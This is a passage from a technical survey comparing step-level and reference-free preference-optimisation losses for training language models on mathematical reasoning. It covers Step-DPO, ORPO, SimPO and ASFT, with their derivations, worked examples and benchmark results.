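Xu and colleagues later retested the released 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and found a similar gain on MATH, from 53.9% to 54.9%. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same step pairs, its MATH score fell from 32.6% to 31.8%, while its GSM8K score rose from 78.5% to 80.1%. The benefit of Step-DPO seems to be small and to depend on the model.

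Lai and colleagues also measured how often the implicit reward was higher for the correct output in about 3,000 held-out pairs. DPO did poorly, and its average reward margin soon stopped growing, whereas Step-DPO did much better. They conclude that models trained with DPO can't pinpoint errors in wrong answers.

This test is probably biased towards Step-DPO. The held-out step pairs appear to come from the same collection as Step-DPO's training data. The DPO model was trained to compare complete answers, but the test used isolated steps after a fixed opening. A fairer test would also include complete solutions, or errors that neither method's data pipeline selected.

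### Labelling steps by resampling

GPT-4 is the expensive part of this pipeline, and researchers have looked for ways to do without it. The usual substitute is resampling, as in Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by the fraction of $N$ continuations that reach the right answer:

$$\hat q(s_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer from continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the correct answer. The change in this score across a step estimates that step's credit under Zhang's causal definition, with the model's own next steps as the alternatives.

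The estimate is noisy when $N$ is small. The standard error can be as high as 0.25 with four continuations and 0.18 with eight.

Turning the score into a yes-or-no label also requires a threshold, which can mislabel steps. In Beth's cookie problem, the model reached the right answer after the wrong step "80 cookies" 5% of the time. If one success in eight continuations is enough to call a step correct, this step passes 34% of the time. If all eight have to succeed, a good step with a 90% success rate passes only 43% of the time. Comparing the scores of two steps that follow the same opening doesn't require a threshold.

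Such labels now routinely replace GPT-4. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, includes a version of Step-DPO as a baseline, with labels from a process reward model and at least eight sampled completions per step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps to see which one caused a failure, then builds pairs from the wrong and corrected versions. CausalFlow is the closest of these approaches to Zhang's definition.

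### Rewards for every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, uses complete solutions again but gives each step its own weight. The weights come from a process reward model. To train it without judging steps individually, they sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step of a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

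Many of these labels are wrong for individual steps, but the errors can average out. Suppose that "two cans hold 6" appears in 20 sampled solutions, 15 of which succeed. The reward model is trained on the label 1 fifteen times and 0 five times, so its best prediction is 0.75, the estimated chance of success from that step. Whole-response DPO might learn about steps through the same averaging, but here a separate classifier does it. Preparing the data took 8.5 hours of GPU time. Sampling extra continuations for each step took far more compute and changed accuracy by only about one point when the reward model chose among 15 solutions.

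If step $i$ has reward $r_i$, its gradient gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

High-scoring steps in a chosen solution get a stronger upward push, and low-scoring steps in a rejected solution get a stronger downward push. A very large $\gamma$ would put all the weight on one step, much as Step-DPO does.

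Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes the weighting mild. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. If the four steps of the wrong tennis-ball solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are about 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, so the correct half still receives 40% of the weight.

The table gives their MATH scores in per cent.

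| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO did best every time, but its lead over Step-DPO was only 0.3 and 0.5 points for the two stronger models. Its large lead over DPO on Qwen2 comes mainly from DPO's collapse in Xu and colleagues' run. When Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen2 model with DPO, its accuracy rose by 0.2 points, so comparing whole solutions doesn't inevitably cause such a collapse.

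Mild step weights seem unlikely to explain a 35-point difference either. The weights add up to 1 within each solution, so even with equal rewards, each step in a four-step solution gets a quarter of the coefficient it has in DPO. Dividing by the number of steps in this way may account for some of the stability.

### Tree search, planted errors and reference solutions

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, get their step pairs from tree search. Their method, SVPO, treats each partial solution as a node in a tree and samples several possible next steps from it. A branch that ends in a right answer counts as +1, and one that ends in a wrong answer counts as −1. Each step's value is the average of the results found below it, with unfinished branches counting as zero. The search then explores promising steps more heavily.

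Two steps from the same node form a pair, and the one with the higher value is the chosen step. If "5 + 6 = 11" leads to the right answer 90% of the time and "5 + 6 = 13" does so 5% of the time, their values are about +0.8 and −0.9 once all branches are complete. SVPO applies the DPO loss to these pairs. It also trains a small extra output layer to predict the values and adds a term that keeps the implicit reward gap close to the predicted value gap.

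A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model that could run Python code scored 56.9% on MATH after SFT, 57.1% with DPO and 59.5% with SVPO. Without the term linking the two gaps, SVPO scored 58.3%, so about half of its lead over DPO depends on this term.

Chen, Liao and colleagues also tested how well the policy's implicit reward distinguished better steps from worse ones. It did very well on the training pairs but poorly on pairs from new problems, a gap they attribute to overfitting. The separate value predictor was more stable. Training on step pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will detect errors in new problems, although Lai and colleagues report good results on their own held-out pairs.

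*Step-Controlled DPO* deliberately generates errors. It keeps the first few steps of a correct solution and resamples the rest at a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. For example, if a wrong token has a 5% chance at the normal temperature of 1 and the right token has the other 95%, the wrong token's chance rises to about 11% at 1.4. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, to a maximum of 1.4. Setting a high temperature from the start tended to produce gibberish. The method repeats the resampling until the model reaches a wrong answer.

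The loss covers everything after the shared steps, so the rejected side can still contain correct lines before the first mistake and lines that merely follow from that mistake. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs. Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it consistently beat plain DPO on three 7-billion-parameter models. One drawback is that some planted errors may be mistakes the model would rarely make at its normal temperature.

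A fourth source of pairs is the worked solutions in existing training sets. *Beyond Step Pruning* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes ISLA, a method in which the chosen step is the next step of the reference solution. The rejected step is whatever the model writes when given the same earlier steps and asked "What is the next step?" This works even for problems the model can't solve, where Step-DPO would find no successful continuation to learn from. Zhao, Min and colleagues used 10,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed in all eight attempts.

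They describe no check that the model's own step is wrong. If it is a correct step in different words, the pair only teaches the policy to imitate the reference solution's style. They reduce this risk by keeping only the steps with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = (\text{accuracy after the reference step} - \text{accuracy before it}) \times (-\text{average token log-probability})$$

The first factor again estimates credit by resampling. The second is large for steps to which the model assigns low probability, and a cap keeps a few strange steps from dominating the ranking.

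Across six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% before training, 52.5% with DPO and 53.7% with all the step pairs. The selected pairs, with 12% as many chosen tokens, raised the average to 55.0%. A random selection of the same size reached 52.0%, slightly below DPO. Which steps are selected seems to matter more here than the step-by-step format.

Zhao, Min and colleagues also argue that nearly identical openings interfere with ordinary DPO, because the loss relies on a large gap between the two responses. When the openings match word for word, their shared tokens cancel exactly, which weakens the argument for those pairs but not for pairs with reworded openings.

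### Branching where the outcome is still open

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for the best step to branch from, then compare complete continuations from there. They split a solution into at most 15 steps and use four continuations to estimate the success rate after each one. The "critical step" is the one that raises this estimate most. The model then continues from that step to produce one right and one wrong solution, which form the pair.

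The critical step can be a correct one. In Beth's faulty solution, only the first line had a positive credit (+0.02), so GPO would ideally branch after "8 dozen", just before the solution went wrong. With only four continuations, noise could easily hide a credit as small as +0.02. Yu and colleagues tried between 2 and 16 continuations and found that using more usually helped, with little gain beyond 12.

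They tested GPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the same hyperparameters as for DPO. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Before | DPO | GPO with the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (all subjects) | 54.1 | 57.1 | 58.9 |

Plain DPO gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, about four standard errors, which counts against the claim by Lai and colleagues that DPO offers "minimal benefits" for long mathematical reasoning. The way Yu and colleagues chose the pairs may have helped. They used the model's own solutions and dropped every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts or in none. GPO's additional 4.4 points are a little under two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent.

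The low starting score may partly reflect a limit on answer length. Pan and colleagues measured 92.4% on MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model before any further training, and its correct answers averaged about 3,700 tokens. Yu and colleagues worked with sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. If that limit also applied in testing, it would have cut off many longer answers, and part of DPO's gain could come from teaching the model to finish sooner. That would still be a real benefit under the limit, but it would be weak evidence of how well DPO corrects reasoning errors.

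Yu and colleagues also combined GPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the model's new attempts. PPO alone reached 79.6% on MATH-500, compared with 79.9% when branching at a random step and 87.9% when branching at the critical step. Together with ISLA's random-selection result, this is good evidence that a shared opening helps most when the branch point is well chosen. Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization, a method from August 2026, also uses the same-prefix idea in reinforcement learning.

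Yu and colleagues report that finding that place made preparing the DPO data take about 1.8 times as long. They also showed 50 students five failed solutions and asked them to pick the most critical step in each from four options. Between 44% and 88% chose GPO's step, compared with 25% expected by chance, although the other three options were random steps.

In their theory, if preferences between two next steps follow the Bradley-Terry model with the steps' advantages as rewards, the optimal policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with a step's advantage in place of a response's reward. The advantage is calculated on the assumption that the reference model finishes the solution. Suppose the reference model chooses the right step 60% of the time, and then succeeds 90% of the time after the right step and 5% after the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy chooses the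 right step 89% of the time.

To match the model, however, the better step in this example should win only 70% of comparisons. If it always wins, the step labels don't determine how strongly training should favour the better step. An answer key for whole solutions has the same limitation.

### How much of the gain needs step pairs?

Plain DPO's results vary by far more than the typical gain from step pairs. DPO lowered the Qwen2 model's MATH score by almost 34 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments and raised a MATH-500 score by 10.8 points in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Among models of at least 7 billion parameters whose scores DPO didn't lower, step and branch methods reportedly beat it by 0.8 to 4.4 points on these two tests. The developers of each method ran these comparisons themselves, so a poorly tuned DPO baseline could account for some of the difference.

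Token weighting can produce similar gains while still training on whole responses. Dutulescu and colleagues' GAW-PO beat DPO by 1.7 points on MATH without needing a judge, resampling or pairs that share an opening. It reduces the penalty on good steps but doesn't identify the bad one. GAW-PO therefore suits data made up of separately written solutions, but step pairs are more precise when someone can build them reliably. No one seems to have compared GAW-PO and Step-DPO on the same model and problems.

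### Right answers that hide wrong steps

Most of these methods use final answers to decide which steps are good, but a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Step-Controlled DPO reports a check of 87 solutions with correct answers, in which 2 of the 369 steps (about 0.5%) contained errors. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The solutions were for GSM8K and MATH problems, and those with visible errors or corrections had already been filtered out.

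Harder problems are riskier because a larger share of the continuations that reach the right answer can start with a wrong step. Suppose a model takes a wrong step 10% of the time, and reaches the right answer 5% of the time after a wrong step and 99% of the time after a right one. Only about 0.6% of its successful continuations start with the wrong step. If, on a harder problem, it takes the wrong step 60% of the time, and succeeds 20% of the time after a wrong step and 50% of the time after a right one, that share rises to 37.5%.

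Such mistakes can do more damage in Step-DPO than in ordinary DPO, because the loss pushes up the probability of only the one chosen step. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest having GPT-4 or a person check the chosen steps as well. Extra resampling also helps if a wrong step usually leads to failure, since its average success rate will be low even when one continuation happens to succeed. But resampling can't catch a wrong step that reliably leads to the right answer, for example because two errors cancel out, so finding those steps requires checking the reasoning itself.

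## How does the odds-ratio loss work without a reference model?

Unlike Step-DPO and its relatives, which change the preference pairs, odds-ratio losses change the DPO loss itself, most visibly by dropping the reference model. The drawbacks of dropping it depend on what it does in DPO.

### What the reference model does in DPO

We can split the DPO margin into a part that training changes and a part that it doesn't:

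$$m = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, treat it as a constant when they compare ten preference losses. This constant only shifts the margin, which changes how soon the sigmoid factor weakens the updates but doesn't affect the direction of the pair's gradient.

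Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, while a wrong one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −25. In DPO, the margin starts at zero, as it does for every pair, because it measures only changes from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reaches 2 when the correct solution's log-probability has risen by 20 relative to the wrong one's. Without the reference term, the margin would start at −3.5, the first updates would be almost twice as strong, and the relative log-probability would have to rise by 55 for the margin to reach 2.

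The drawback of the subtraction is that the margin can be positive while the wrong solution is still more probable than the correct one. After a gain of 20 units, for example, the margin is 2, but the wrong solution is still about 3.3 million times ($e^{15}$) as probable. Meng, Xia and Chen found in *SimPO* that this is common in chat data. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

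The reference model also corrects for length. Long responses have low log-probabilities under both models, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of length. If we delete the reference term, we need another correction, and the usual choice is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. In the example, this gives −0.30 for the correct solution and −0.25 for the wrong one, which are nearly equal. When Meng, Xia and Chen trained a model with neither correction, it wrote long, repetitive text. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% when they divided by length.

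### From token probabilities to an odds ratio

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, used SFT to train a 350-million-parameter OPT model on only the chosen replies from a chat preference dataset. The rejected replies became more likely along with the chosen ones, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues saw much the same with GSM8K solutions. The two replies to a prompt share a topic, a format and many phrases, and the SFT loss has no term that penalises the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds such a term to SFT, so that a single training stage can teach both the task and the preference.

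The first ingredient is the length-normalised probability of a response:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The odds-ratio loss uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, $P$. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, $P$ is 0.71, although the probability of the whole response is 0.36. The loss then converts $P$ to odds, $P/(1-P)$, which are 2.46 in this example.

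Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the normalised quantity $P$ is not strictly a probability. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times as likely to write the response as not to, which would be right if $P$ were an ordinary probability. But a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each has $P = 0.9$ and odds of 9, and the model writes it only about once in 38,000 attempts. It is safer to think of $P$ as the probability of a typical token.

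ORPO then compares the odds of the two responses and applies the same log-sigmoid as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$$

$P_w$ and $P_l$ are the values of $P$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The term $-\log P_w$ is the usual SFT loss averaged over tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$. If $P_w = 0.8$ and $P_l = 0.6$, the odds are 4 and 1.5, their ratio is 2.67 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ is 0.32. The SFT loss is 0.22, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is 0.25. If the two values were swapped, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ would be 1.30. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ therefore starts at a different value for each pair, and it falls below $\log 2$ only when the policy gives the chosen response a higher $P$ than the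 rejected one.

Using odds instead of probabilities makes a difference only because of the averaging over length. Without it, the 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003, so $1-P$ is 0.99997 and the odds are practically equal to the probability. The odds ratio then becomes a probability ratio, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ becomes the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference terms.

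### Savings and safeguards

DPO runs both responses through the model being trained and the reference model, which makes four forward passes per pair. ORPO needs only two and doesn't keep a second model in memory. Training time falls by less than half, because both methods also have to compute gradients. If computing the gradient for a response takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, then dropping the reference passes saves a quarter of the computation.

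Measurements on similar losses are in line with this estimate. Meng, Xia and Chen report in *SimPO* that their reference-free loss took about 20% less time than an ordinary implementation of DPO and used about 10% less GPU memory. They add that DPO could use as little memory if the reference model were run separately beforehand. This would still take four forward passes, but anyone who trains on the same pairs repeatedly could store the reference log-probabilities and reuse them.

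Without a reference model, the policy can drift further from its starting point. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reference-free training can be less stable than DPO when updates are aggressive, although DPO's fixed reference also becomes less relevant as training goes on. Meng, Xia and Chen saw no collapse in well-tuned runs and found that the policy stayed reasonably close to its starting point. They attribute this partly to a small learning rate and varied data, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

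ORPO's SFT term is a partial safeguard that keeps the policy close to the chosen responses instead of the starting model. For mathematics, this seems a sensible substitute if the chosen solutions are correct and varied. It does nothing to preserve abilities that the training data don't cover.

### Results on chat

Hong and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two collections of preferences between assistant replies. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 0.1% after SFT, 0.8% after SFT and DPO, and 6.4% after ORPO. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 9.4% with ORPO, compared with 7.7% for Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat version, trained with RLHF. Hong and colleagues' best Mistral model scored 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO.

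Some of these comparisons are weak evidence about the loss itself. Llama 2 Chat was trained on different data, and when Hong and colleagues trained their own Llama 2 model with SFT and DPO, its output was too poor to evaluate. That run shows DPO can fail under those settings, but a working baseline would have been more informative.

They also ran controlled comparisons on smaller OPT models, using a separate reward model to score the replies. On HH-RLHF, ORPO's replies outscored DPO's 41.7% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8%. ORPO had a clear advantage over DPO only in the largest model.

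None of these experiments used GSM8K or MATH. The closest evidence is the mathematics category of MT-Bench, where Hong and colleagues found their Mistral models weak and suspected that the training data lacked suitable examples. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the scores for mathematics, reasoning and information extraction, and raised those for role-play, the humanities and STEM. MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories, so these differences could easily be noise.

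### The gradient and the factor 1/(1 − P)

The log odds are $\log P - \log(1-P)$. Differentiating the second part gives $\nabla\log(1-P) = -\frac{P}{1-P}\nabla\log P$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \Big(1+\frac{P}{1-P}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log P = \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P}{1-P}$$

The log-sigmoid contributes the same kind of factor as in DPO, and the gradient of the comparison is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\delta\Big[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{1-P_l}\Big], \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1+\text{odds}(y_w)/\text{odds}(y_l)}$$

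(The formula printed in *ORPO* lacks the minus sign.) The factor $\delta$ is 0.5 when the odds are equal and approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The factor $1/(1-P)$ is new, and it grows with $P$:

| $P$ | Odds | $1/(1-P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

Hong and colleagues' formula implies that the denominators amplify the gradient more when the likelihood is high, although they write that this happens when it "is low". A response with $P = 0.9$ gets seven times the amplification of one with $P = 0.3$.

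The two factors partly offset each other. If $P_w = 0.9$ and $P_l = 0.5$, then $\delta$ is 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the chosen response and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the rejected one. The update is strongest when the policy assigns a high probability to the rejected response. With $P_w = 0.5$ and $P_l = 0.9$, the coefficients are 1.8 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one. This matters for mathematics because a fluent wrong solution can have a high $P$.

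The factor $1/(1-P)$ also counteracts the $1-p$ in the softmax gradient, which makes the gradient very small for near-certain tokens. If every token in a response had the same probability, the two would cancel exactly, and a confident response would get as large a gradient at the logits as an uncertain one. Real responses contain both near-certain and uncertain tokens, and the factor multiplies the gradient of each equally, so a token with probability 0.99 still gets a fiftieth of the gradient of a token with probability 0.5.

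### The faulty step gets no special treatment

Since $\log P$ is an average over tokens, each token of the rejected response gets the coefficient

$$-\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{|y_l|\,(1-P_l)}$$

Every quantity in this expression is computed for the pair or for a whole response, not for individual tokens. So if the two tennis-ball solutions have no shared opening, the faulty addition gets a quarter of the total downward coefficient, as in DPO. The odds ratio changes the size of that total but not each token's share of it.

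Averaging log-probabilities over length makes a single error affect the odds ratio less in a longer solution. Suppose the correct and the wrong solution both have 40 tokens. In each, the policy gives 39 tokens a probability of 0.95. At the decisive position, it gives 0.90 to the right number and 0.05 to the wrong one. Then $P_w = 0.95$ and $P_l = 0.88$, the odds ratio is 2.46 and $\delta$ is 0.29. If the solutions have 400 tokens and still differ in one number, the odds ratio is only 1.14 and $\delta$ is 0.47. The policy already strongly prefers the right number, but the loss keeps pushing almost as hard as it would if the odds were equal. DPO sums log-probabilities instead, so the wrong number's contribution to the gap doesn't shrink as the solutions get longer.

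Dropping the reference model also removes the main theoretical argument for credit assignment, which is Rafailov and colleagues' result about the log-ratios of an optimal policy. ORPO has no such ratios. Its log odds are a nonlinear function of the response's average token log-probability, so they don't split into token scores that add up. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the odds score, unlike DPO's score, doesn't come directly from a reinforcement learning objective. A model trained with ORPO may still learn which steps are bad by comparing many pairs, but there is no equivalent theorem about what its token probabilities should mean.

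### A shared opening no longer cancels

In DPO, the upward and downward pushes on a shared opening cancel. In ORPO they generally differ in size, and the comparison gives a shared token a net upward push proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|(1-P_w)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|(1-P_l)}$$

If $P_w = 0.90$, $P_l = 0.88$ and both solutions have 50 tokens, the result is 0.200 − 0.167 = +0.033, and the shared steps become more likely. If the chosen solution instead has 80 tokens, the result is 0.125 − 0.167 = −0.042, and the comparison lowers the probability of correct steps that both solutions contain. The sign changes when the chosen solution has 60 tokens.

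When $P$ is close to 1, $1-P$ is close to $-\log P$, so $|y|(1-P)$ is roughly the negative log-probability of the whole response. The comparison therefore tends to raise the probability of the shared opening when the chosen solution is more probable than the rejected one, and to lower it when the chosen solution is less probable, often because it is longer. A careful correct solution may well be longer than a wrong one that skips a step.

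The downward push on shared steps follows from the formulas, but Hong and colleagues did not measure it. The SFT term gives every chosen token, shared or not, an upward push of $1/|y_w|$, which is 0.0125 for the 80-token solution. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the comparison subtracts only 0.0019, so the net push on the shared steps is still clearly upward. It turns downward if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.67 or the SFT term is removed. Hong and colleagues used values of 0.1 to 0.25 for their main chat models, at which the SFT term would easily outweigh the comparison in this example.

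The weight $\lambda$ also affects whether the probability of a whole response rises or falls. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues generalise the condition for likelihood displacement to losses that push the two responses with different strengths. An SFT term increases the push on the chosen response without changing the push on the rejected one, so the chosen response is more likely to gain probability. We can apply this to ORPO using the earlier example, where the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses had lengths of 2 and 5 and a dot product of 6. If both responses have the same number of tokens and $P = 0.8$, the comparison has a strength of $2.5\lambda$, relative to 1 for the SFT term, and the log-probabilities change by the following amounts in arbitrary units.

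| $\lambda$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.5 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −17.75 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −41.5 |

Hong and colleagues saw the same three patterns when they trained Mistral on UltraFeedback. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones didn't become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely. The numbers in the table are invented, so the exact match is partly luck, but the order of the patterns follows from the algebra. At a low $\lambda$, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild correction.

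### Is an odds ratio milder than a probability ratio?

Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they expected a probability ratio to suppress rejected responses too much during SFT. They reasoned that the log odds ratio varies over a wider range than the log probability ratio, so a smaller difference between the responses' probabilities is enough to make the loss low.

When both ratios have the same scale, an odds ratio requires a smaller drop in the rejected response's probability than a probability ratio does. Suppose the chosen response has $P_w = 0.9$ and training continues until the number inside the sigmoid reaches 2. The rejected response then has to fall to $P_l = 0.55$ with an odds ratio, compared with 0.12 with a probability ratio.

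But a probability-ratio loss can multiply the log-ratio by any factor. With a factor of 10, the rejected response's probability only has to fall to 0.74, which makes the probability ratio milder than the odds ratio. To illustrate their argument, Hong and colleagues drew pairs of probabilities at random and multiplied the log probability ratio by 0.2 or 1. DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies a sum over tokens, so for a 200-token response it is equivalent to multiplying the average log-ratio per token by 20.

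*SimPO* provides a direct comparison, because its loss is a length-normalised probability ratio with an adjustable scale and no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P_w-\beta\log P_l-\gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the target margin between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Meng, Xia and Chen recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. If the two responses share an opening, its effects on the loss cancel only when the responses are equally long. When the chosen response is longer, SimPO pushes down the probability of the shared tokens, and it has no SFT term to offset this.

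Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow PO*, show how close the two losses are. When the two responses have similar values of $P$,

$$\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)} \approx \frac{1}{1-P_l}\big(\log P_w-\log P_l\big)$$

ORPO's comparison is therefore approximately SimPO's without $\gamma$, and with a separate $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_l)$ for each pair. SimPO's recommended range for $\beta$ corresponds to rejected responses with $P_l$ between 0.5 and 0.6. For a rejected response with $P_l = 0.9$, ORPO has an effective $\beta$ of 10, so its gradient is large at first but fades while the margin is still small. As $P_l$ falls, the effective $\beta$ falls towards 1, so the odds ratio becomes less mild when the rejected response is already unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that $\gamma$ acts as a substitute for the reference model, since adding the same constant to DPO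 made its results worse.

Hong and colleagues tested their argument by training with each ratio on UltraFeedback. With the probability ratio, the log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4. With the odds ratio, this happened only once the model had begun to overfit. But both runs used the same hyperparameters, so the result may reflect the scale as much as the type of ratio. Gorbatovski and colleagues later gave ORPO an adjustable scale.

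A better argument for the odds ratio is that, even when the chosen response is already likely, an odds-ratio loss can still improve a great deal by making it more likely. Raising $P_w$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the log probability ratio but 2.40 to the log odds ratio. At that point, a loss based on the probability ratio can improve substantially only by making the rejected response less likely, as Cho and colleagues observed of DPO. Changing the scale of the probability ratio does not remove this limitation.

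### Scoring each response separately

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, use the same odds but don't compare the two responses with each other. Their method, aligned supervised fine-tuning, asks for high odds on the chosen response and low odds on the rejected one, and adds the result to the SFT loss as ORPO does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big)$$

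The sigmoid of the log odds is just $P$, so the odds disappear from the formula. As Gorbatovski and colleagues show, what remains is a likelihood term for the chosen response and an "unlikelihood" term for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)$$

The first term repeats the SFT loss, so only the second adds anything to it. Researchers had used the second term since 2019 to discourage unwanted tokens such as repetitions. It depends on averaging over length, because without the average $1-P_l$ would be practically 1 for any long response and the penalty would vanish.

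Gorbatovski and colleagues also derive an exact relation between the two methods:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}+\lambda\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so it can't exceed 1 and its logarithm is never positive. ASFT's loss is therefore never lower than ORPO's. With $P_w = 0.8$ and $P_l = 0.6$, ASFT's alignment term is 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.14. The bracket is 0.44 and its logarithm is −0.82. Adding that to 1.14 gives 0.32, the same value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ as before.

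The extra term makes ORPO sensitive to the gap between the responses. In ASFT, the rejected response's log-probability gets a downward coefficient equal to its odds, whatever $P_w$ is. For a pair with $P_w = 0.99$ and $P_l = 0.5$, which the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, ASFT's coefficient on the rejected response is 1, while ORPO's is only 0.02. If the rejected solution contains several correct steps, ASFT keeps lowering their probability long after ORPO has nearly stopped.

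Wang and colleagues argue that their loss balances the two responses because its derivatives with respect to $P_w$ and $P_l$ approach the same size when training succeeds. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are not balanced in this way. The chosen response's derivative stays at size 1, while the rejected response's falls from 9 at $P_l = 0.9$ to 0.11 at $P_l = 0.1$. This decline is useful because it stops the loss from pushing down the probability of an already unlikely response indefinitely.

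With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, ASFT won 32.5% of its comparisons with a fixed GPT-4 baseline, DPO 31.8% and ORPO 28.4%. The test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries with a language model as the judge. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so ASFT's lead over DPO could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues report that ASFT made more errors in mathematics, but they give no scores. They suggest that preference training may not make the chosen solutions more likely. That explanation is doubtful for ASFT, because both the SFT loss and the first alignment term directly train the model to make the chosen response more likely. The training data are at least as plausible a cause, since UltraFeedback consists mainly of general instructions and contains few pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem.

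## What happens when the odds-ratio loss is applied at every step?

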